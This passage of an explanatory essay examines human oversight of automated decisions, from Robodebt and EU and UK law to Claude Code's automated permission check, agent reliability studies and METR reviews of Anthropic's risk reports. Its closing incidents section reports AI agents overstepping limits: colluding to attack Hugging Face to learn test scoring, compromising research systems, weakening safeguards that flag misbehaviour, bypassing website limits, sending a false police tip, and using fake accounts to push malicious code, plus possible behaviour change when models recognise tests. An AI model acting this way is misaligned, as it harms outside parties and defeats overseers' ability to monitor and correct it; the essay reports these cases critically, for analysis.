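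These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU amended the Act to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained how to comply or who the overseer is supposed to be. She writes that at many companies, the overseer is a former employee whom the company laid off to pay for AI and then rehired as a contractor to supervise it.

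The Act would probably have applied to the Dutch risk model, which learned from data, but not to a European version of Robodebt. It excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt did little more than compare two figures and divide one of them by the number of fortnights. Carney thinks it is a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making. Limits that depend on how sophisticated software is can fail to cover simple programs, which have already done great damage.

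### Britain's looser rules

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there have been able to make significant decisions by machine on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, so they still apply to decisions about many disability benefits. For other decisions, organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to step in.

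The British law addresses the rubber-stamping of automated decisions more directly than the GDPR, because it treats a decision as solely automated when there was no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. But for most decisions, a person now gets involved only after an automated decision has been made, and only if the affected person asks. Robodebt also gave people a chance to respond, and in the pilots most of them did not. Some had moved house and never got the letter. Others confirmed their yearly earnings, which were correct, without being warned that the software would then average them.

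### Green's objection and the case for a named official

Green's wider objection is that promising human oversight can get a flawed algorithm approved. When critics warn that the algorithm might make serious mistakes, the agency promises that an official will review each case. This appears to answer the critics, so the agency goes ahead, although there is little evidence that the official will catch the mistakes.

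Green would require an agency to show first that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. Robodebt would have failed the first step because the department launched it without properly evaluating its pilots.

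Carney doubts that governments would submit to this kind of scrutiny when money is at stake. Large savings measures come out of the budget process, and he thinks political and financial pressure makes governments unlikely to announce or test them in advance. The Robodebt proposal that ministers approved did not mention averaging, so they might have given the public the same incomplete account.

Besides helping to catch errors, a named official who has to sign a decision can be asked for reasons, and a court can examine them. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the software had calculated the debt, so people could dispute only the total. Australia also uses a secret algorithm to sort unemployed people into different levels of support. Carney points out that they cannot appeal the result to the tribunal, because in law it is not yet a final decision. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026)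 argued that when people appeal against some newer automated assessments, the reviewer can only order the system to assess them again.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) thought that decisions about benefits need human discretion and that in some cases a human should make the final decision. Its formal recommendations were more modest. It called for a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how each automated process works, and published rules and algorithms that outside experts can examine. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions.

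A named official and Green's evidence test protect against different failures. The official lets people get their own decisions corrected, but only if they appeal. Only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, so appeals could never have stopped Robodebt, whereas an audit of a few hundred averaged debts in 2016 would have exposed the flaw. But an audit would not have helped a Dutch mother with a missing receipt, who needed an official with the power to decide that doubt about €1,000 did not justify taking back €9,000.

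### What the governments reversed

The best evidence that Robodebt's fault lay in its design rather than its automation is a manual version the department tried in 2015, in which staff raised debts from the same tax figures when recipients did not respond. A clerk doing the calculation by hand would have produced the same false $3,900. Paul Henman, an Australian social policy researcher, has argued that Robodebt was not a technological failure, and blames a public service too eager to please ministers.

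The bad rule produced so many false debts because its use was automated. No minister could have hired enough clerks to send 20,000 notices a week. Automation also removed most of the people who might have complained about the rule, since clerks who phoned recipients would have heard the same explanation again and again. Some staff did object. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in 2017 about the false debts, without success.

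Australia withdrew the averaged debts and the Netherlands abandoned its risk model in 2020, but both governments still use computers to run their benefit systems. The Australian reversal also depended on luck, because averaging happened to contradict the statute. Carney doubts that, under the safeguards of the time, anything short of a change of government would have ended a scheme that was legal but had all of Robodebt's other faults.

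Scholars of public administration have written about how Robodebt destroyed trust in government. That distrust has not stopped officials from automating further, perhaps because claimants cannot get benefits from anyone else. A disability law amended in 2026 lets computer programs take some administrative actions, as long as the person affected receives notice that a program took the action. The government promised a general framework for automated decisions only in July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission asked for one. In September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

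Australia's penalties for unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations have since gone through a similar cycle. A partly automated system suspended or cancelled their payments, and in August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that the department had not kept the system in line with the law. By then the department had begun to halt the harshest penalties, and that December it promised that public servants would always take part in decisions to impose them. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the penalties were about to resume after more than two years. The department said it was changing the software and improving staff training. Welfare advocates replied that it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

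## AI agents in software and office work

A software developer who uses an AI agent decides how closely to supervise it and can change the setting in seconds, whereas people claiming Australian benefits could not opt out of Robodebt. Mistakes in code are also easier to find and undo than most mistakes in medicine or government, because developers can run a program to see whether it works and return to an earlier version if it doesn't. If people hand decisions to AI agents at all, they will probably do so first in software.

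Claude Code, a coding agent sold by Anthropic, provides the most detailed record of how this happened. A developer describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs commands on the developer's computer. These commands range from listing the files in a folder to permanently deleting them. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default showed a permission prompt before each action and waited for the user's approval.

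### More freedom and more interruptions

Many users turned approval prompts off as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the moment the agent stops.

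Automatic approval and interruptions can both rise as users gain experience, because a user who stops approving each action needs another way to correct the agent. If the agent is about to edit the wrong file, a user who approves each action can refuse the edit. With automatic approval, the user has to notice the mistake and interrupt the agent while it is working.

This switch probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If it did, and both kinds of session had similar numbers of turns, users would interrupt about 1% of turns in ordinary sessions and 21% in automatically approved ones. Anthropic suggests two other reasons. Experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in, and they may attempt harder tasks that need more guidance.

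Users may interrupt an agent more often without watching for danger. They most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were checking whether the work was going well, and someone can do that closely and still miss a command that deletes a database.

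The experienced users also used the agent unusually often. The study included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it was published had averaged about five a day. Such enthusiasts may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

The longest stretches of unsupervised work grew too. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were becoming more trusting or more ambitious. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its own staff behaved as if they agreed. Between August and December 2025, they went from stepping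 in 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Why Anthropic stopped asking

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began replacing the permission prompts with an automated check as the default for individual and team subscribers. The check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user. Large business customers could wait, and anyone could switch back. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

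*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for the change. Users had approved 97% of permission prompts, which the company took as a sign that many were clicking without reading. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started a task.

Neither figure is strong evidence of how closely users pay attention. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. But the gap between the figures suggests that users exercise more judgement when they have an opinion about the question. For example, a developer knows whether a website needs a new payment page but may have no opinion on the individual commands used to build it.

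Many users had also stopped reviewing altogether. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules exempting some commands from approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were bypassing them. The new default could give users like these a check they didn't have before.

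### An experiment on approval fatigue

To find out how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

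The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row is the most useful for deciding whether to keep human approval alongside the check. Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to spot. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

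Testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout. Anthropic describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so many would pass 50 in a day. Under the rule for when review is worthwhile, a reviewer who catches 5% of errors is worth a tenth of one who catches half.

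Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click through prompts without reading them also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for part of the difference.

### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic reported that business users who adopted the automated check submitted about 25% more proposed changes to their shared code, though the teams that adopted it may already have been the busiest. The company sells the product, benefits when its agents can run for longer, and designed the experiment that compared the check with human reviewers. Still, the check stopped 800 commands that people approved, while people stopped six that the check allowed. Only a very badly biased experiment would produce that difference if people were the better reviewers.

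The testers were not working on their own projects, so they probably read less carefully than a developer who stood to lose a month of work. But a developer who had been approving prompts for a year may have been more bored than the testers, who had only one session. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

The choice of commands could also have favoured the software. The danger was clear from the commands themselves, so recognising it took no knowledge of the project. Developers sometimes know things that can't be learned from a command, such as that a folder with an ordinary name holds the only copy of a customer's records. The experiment is weak evidence about how people and the check would compare in such cases.

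Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is weaker than the experiment. The company had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as serious as damage to a live system, such as deleted customer data. The figure was 2.4% for those with the automated check.

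These percentages do not measure the risk of an ordinary session, because they leave out how often each kind is flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatically checked ones. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 checked ones, reversing the result. Those flagging rates are invented, but they are consistent with the published comparison. People also chose which mode to use, and may have chosen differently for different work.

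The check was compared with a typical user clicking through prompts, much as Waymo compares its cars with average drivers. Beating a tired reviewer doesn't show that the check is good enough when one mistake could be ruinous, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. The company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

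That advice is consistent with the experiment, in which testers did badly at picking out one dangerous command from a long series of routine ones. Someone who sees a single request in a week, clearly marked as affecting the live payment system, has a much easier job. The Swedish breast-screening trial divided the work in a similar way, but a radiologist still looked at every scan, whereas nobody looks at the commands that the automated check allows.

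### Reviewing the result instead of the steps

Several companies now review an agent's finished work rather than each of its actions. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the proposed changes in the morning. At Adobe, agents build and check the pages that show prices in more than 90 countries, then pass the finished changes to engineers. Nobody watches an agent working at 3 a.m., but people still decide whether to use the result.

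This arrangement gives people fewer decisions, and ones they are better at making. It works well if the agent's mistakes stay inside the code it hands over, because an engineer can reject the code. But a review the next morning is too late to stop an action that takes effect immediately. The automated check once stopped Claude from publishing an internal Anthropic report on a public website after an upload to a company drive had failed.

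In February Anthropic had argued that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It said the rules should focus on whether someone is in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. The later experiment supports the argument against approving every action, at least for long runs of routine prompts. Anthropic's proposed standard is harder to apply, because a user who could intervene at any time may not be watching.

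### Who decides what to build

Developers who no longer approve each command still make most of the larger choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and judged whether the person or the agent had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

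Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to build a page where customers can cancel their orders. The owner decides that customers can cancel within 24 hours, and the agent decides how to store the cancellations, which existing code to change and how to test the result. If the agent changes the order database and loses last year's records, the damage results from an execution decision, even though the owner made every decision that seemed important. People who do a large share of the planning therefore control the purpose of the work but have much less control over its side effects.

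The 70% figure is also consistent with a lot of delegation, since agents made nearly a third of the planning decisions and the study covered only sessions in which a person took part. Many agents run on a schedule or inside another program without anyone instructing them along the way, and Anthropic says this accounts for a substantial share of use.

People who knew more about their subject handed over more work at a time. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts also succeeded more often. By the study's strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge. Knowledge of the problem, such as an accountant's knowledge of accounting, mattered more than a background in programming.

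This makes it harder to argue that people delegate mainly because they don't understand the work. But the AI model rated people's expertise partly by how precise their instructions were, and precise instructions would get more done regardless of the writer's expertise. Bainbridge's concern about later generations also applies, since today's experts learned their subjects before they had agents to do the work.

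### Advice, drafts and tasks taken from colleagues

People delegate less to agents outside software. In Anthropic's February study of agents that other companies had built on its models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The study may have overstated human involvement, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved.

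People supervised agents less on complex tasks, where checking is most difficult. They were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. This may be because complex tasks have more steps to approve, or because more experienced people run them.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on a July survey by the polling company Ipsos of a representative sample of 1,106 employed Americans. The survey covered ten common tasks, including analysing data, reading documents and keeping records. One in five workers said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

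The change is smaller than the headline suggests. AI did most or all of the work for 10% of the people who design software or computer systems, and for less than 7% of those who do any of the other tasks. Usually it did only part of the work. Workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it, so they have a reason to hand over more. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

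These workers kept 66% of AI outputs with no more than minor edits, but only 6% unchanged. Most of them evidently looked at what the AI had produced, which many people approving permission prompts do not appear to do. But a person can change a few words in a summary without comparing it with the original document, and the survey did not measure whether the outputs were correct.

Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude using a system that let them analyse the conversations without reading them. They found that people brought Claude weightier matters than many had assumed. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, especially when they wanted professional guidance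 on legal or financial questions.

Much of this use is closer to taking advice than to delegating. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted its answers instead of copying them. For example, a tenant might ask what a clause in a lease means, then decide whether to sign. But people varied in how well they understood the answers. If the tenant can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, Claude's answer may effectively decide whether they sign.

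### What people say they want

Surveys also show that people want to hand over work but keep some control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), if the AI could do everything.

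| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Across all nine areas, people wanted AI to do the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They were willing to give it a large part in booking a trip but a much smaller one in comforting someone. Work tasks averaged 1.96, slightly below the middle of the scale. People were divided on personal finance, with sizeable groups at both ends of the scale.

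The participants knew more about AI than most people, and 62% had a positive view of it. A sample of the whole country would probably be more reluctant.

Trust in the AI predicted these wishes better than anything else the researchers measured. For each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, people's desire for automation was almost half a point higher. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, which resembles the pattern among Claude Code users. Using it may have increased their trust, or those who trusted it may have been the first to try it. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it, and making the AI more accurate would not address that worry.

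Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". This is close to what Anthropic now recommends to developers. Yet when participants described in their own words how the AI should work, only 8.8% of their answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what it did. Requests for help or suggestions appeared in 66% of the answers, and requests for the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself appeared in 48%. Many people may not have mentioned the final say because they take it for granted.

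An earlier study by Shao and colleagues, which Wheeler and colleagues summarise, examined paid work in more detail, covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with the AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. Workers may have been protecting their jobs or known about parts of the work that the experts overlooked, just as the security that lift operators provided was overlooked.

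Stating a preference in a survey takes little effort, but reviewing an agent's work takes time throughout the day. The developers who turned off their permission prompts might well have told a researcher that they wanted to approve important actions. The prompts didn't separate those actions from the rest, so developers had to approve hundreds of actions to keep control of a few.

### Companies that bar autonomous decisions

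Employers can also prohibit an agent from making certain decisions alone. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG asks about this in its quarterly survey of executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, 49% of the companies had defined high-risk situations in which they prohibited AI from deciding autonomously, and 62% were building, testing or deploying agents. At least 13% were therefore working with agents without having defined any such situation.

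Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, reports results from KPMG's separate survey of technology companies. The share identifying high-risk uses where they bar autonomous decisions rose from 22% to 67% in a single quarter, while the share deploying agents reached 100%. The rise to 67% should not be applied to companies in general, among which that share is 49%.

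Even for technology companies, the jump is hard to interpret. KPMG's technology survey in the previous quarter had only 100 respondents. Chance would almost never produce a rise of 45 percentage points between two samples of that size, but a change in who answered or how they understood the question could. Other answers in the same survey have moved almost as sharply. In the second quarter, KPMG reported a 40-point rise in the share of technology leaders who said access to cheaper AI was influencing their strategy. Companies probably did write more prohibitions in 2026, but the number may not have tripled in three months.

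Companies have tended to restrict agents more as they use them more. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), 45% of executives said in the second quarter of 2025 that they were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require a human in the loop, up from 28%. CIO Dive reported that this share was more than 60% a quarter later, and that the share of companies deploying agents had risen from 11% to over 40% since the start of the year. More restrictions can therefore be a sign of more delegation, since a company without agents has no reason to limit them.

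Executives have come to use "human in the loop" more loosely. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for the second quarter, 52% chose having a person validate agents' outputs without overseeing each action or decision, making it the most popular way to limit the risk from agents. KPMG calls this "human-in-the-loop", but the agent acts alone until it has output to review, as at Nuro and Adobe. A lack of human oversight skills was among the biggest obstacles to using agents, named by 43% of executives.

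Other surveys suggest that companies are uneasy about how much they have handed over to AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, while 87% saw a gap in how they approved and controlled it. EY (2026), another consulting firm, also found that controls were not keeping up with autonomous systems. These firms sell advice on AI, so they benefit when clients think they have a problem. The share with AI that can act alone is also far higher than the 2% of British financial firms that gave agents a high degree of autonomy. This is probably because an AI that sorts email without asking would count towards the first figure but not the second.

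Employees have become warier too. Executives at 20% of the companies in KPMG's second-quarter survey reported that their staff resisted AI agents, up from 5% three months earlier. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) attributes the resistance partly to concerns about trust and ethics, which 53% cited, and to extra work and complexity, which almost as many cited. Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026) reports that nearly half of the business leaders in KPMG's global survey had scaled back agents because they cost more than they were worth.

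How well a prohibition works depends on how it defines a decision. Suppose a company forbids AI to reject job applicants, but its AI agent ranks 300 of them and shows a manager only the top ten. The manager still makes every decision the policy mentions, but no person reviews the other 290 applicants. Under the European court's ruling on credit scores, that ranking might count as a decision, but a company's own policy need not define it as one.

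## Expert assessments of how reliable AI agents are

Good evidence supports companies that bar AI agents from high-risk decisions. Agents can finish some programming tasks that would take a person weeks, according to a progress report by METR (2026). But when researchers repeat a task with the same agent, it often succeeds on one run and fails on the next. In 2026, agents also broke into real computer systems during tests, and their developers didn't always notice quickly. If the company that built an agent can't tell how often it will fail badly, a hospital or bank that buys it is even less likely to know.

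This is a stronger argument for keeping people in charge than a list of things AI can't do, because such lists go out of date within months.

### Why long tasks go wrong

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing the task correctly is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. To finish 99.9% of such tasks correctly, the agent would have to get about 99.999% of steps right, which is one mistake in every 100,000 steps.

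Agents often notice and fix their mistakes, which changes the result a great deal. The table keeps the 1% error rate and varies how many of its mistakes the agent corrects.

| Share of mistakes corrected | Chance that the 100-step task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% |

An agent can therefore manage long tasks without being almost perfect at every step, if it can find and undo its errors. Programmers' tests make both fairly easy. But if one of the 100 steps is an irreversible payment that the agent gets wrong 1% of the time, it will fail the whole task at least 1% of the time, however well it does the other steps.

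Real mistakes also tend to cluster. An agent might make no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten and get 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. It would still average one mistake per 100 steps, but it would finish 90% of its tasks rather than 37%. An employer could accept that failure rate if someone could predict which tasks the agent would fail.

### Measuring reliability separately from success

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested agents on this and other aspects of reliability. They used 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files, and 26 tasks handling requests from an airline's customers. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made the agents'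 tools fail, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were.

Their measure of consistency doesn't depend on how often the agent succeeds overall. If *p* is the share of runs of one task that succeed, the score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistency matters because customers need every run to be good. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each run will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, which is enough for a demonstration, but it will succeed all five times only 33% of the time.

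Across about two years of new models, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general tasks. Even the best models were inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

The results on confidence were mixed. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence more closely matched how often they were right. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its reports don't help a supervisor choose which tasks to check. Companies that want people to review only the doubtful cases need agents that can separate likely successes from likely failures. This ability generally improved on the airline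 tasks but not on the general tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

Newer agents broke fewer of the airline's rules, and most violations were minor. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The study covers a narrow range of work, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have built stronger models than the ones it tested. Errors in the tests can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They found that the agents looked better calibrated on the 26 tasks than on the full set, since they no longer lost marks for being confident about right answers.

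Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the reliability an agent needs depends on how much it does alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) contrasts the release of AI agents with Waymo's approach. Waymo made its cars reliable in a small, sunny, well-mapped area before it expanded, while developers released AI agents to everyone at once, with reliability lagging behind.

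### OpenAI's figures on its own researchers

OpenAI is unusually well placed to observe agents doing real work because its researchers use them all day. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often these agents finish a task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March | Completed unaided, October |
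|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A company deciding what to delegate needs to know about this difference, which a single reliability figure would not show.

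OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so the increase since March may not reflect progress in the models alone. If they stopped assigning tasks the agent was likely to fail, the success rate would rise even with the same agent. If they began assigning harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

An agent can succeed at a task with help, such as a hint from a person halfway through. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to deploy a system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that in November OpenAI still considered people central to AI development.

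But OpenAI's researchers could not have watched everything their agents did. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays of labour for every human workday. Even if every researcher had spent the whole day watching one agent, more than two-thirds of the agents' work would have gone unwatched.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

METR tests new models and reviews what developers say about their risks. In June it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 could probably not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. METR had too few sufficiently hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities.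 By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued in August that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, which means an AI pursuing aims that its developers did not intend, was low for its models as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

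The reviewers found the evidence in Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

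METR had reached a similar conclusion in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. The report argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model could not do the work. The reviewers said they would probably have disagreed if they had seen only Anthropic's evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk of catastrophe low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

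METR agreed mainly because the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. That is the best reason for thinking agents are safe, but the same progress that makes them more useful removes it. If better safeguards had been the main reason, the conclusion might have carried over to stronger models.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

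On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused one form of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that on August 18 the company said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad AI behaviour.

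Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests incorrectly and connected it to the real internet. These cases are partly human mistakes, since Claude was doing the kind of work the test called for, in the wrong place. Anthropic's slowness to find them is more worrying, since its first search missed a January incident that nobody then identified until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

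Claude also caused problems in less specialised work. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. Fortune reported that in one case it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

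The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. During one of its tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagreed over whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested.

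If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a long record of good test results is weak evidence of how it will behave at work. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that training may teach models to do well on safety tests without making them safer. She also writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control.

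These incidents happened mostly in tests, where developers give agents difficult goals and sometimes remove the usual safeguards. An AI agent handling customer service for a bank is much less likely to attack another company. But the incidents persuaded some of the people who build these systems that more caution is needed. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

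### What experts say in surveys

In 2022 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether, by 2035, people would easily be able to control most of the AI-aided decisions that matter to their lives. *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reported that 56% of the 540 who answered said no. The sample wasn't random, because the organisers invited people they knew of and counted whoever replied, and the experts answered before ChatGPT was released. The question was also about control rather than reliability, so an expert might have said no because they expected the machines to become very good.

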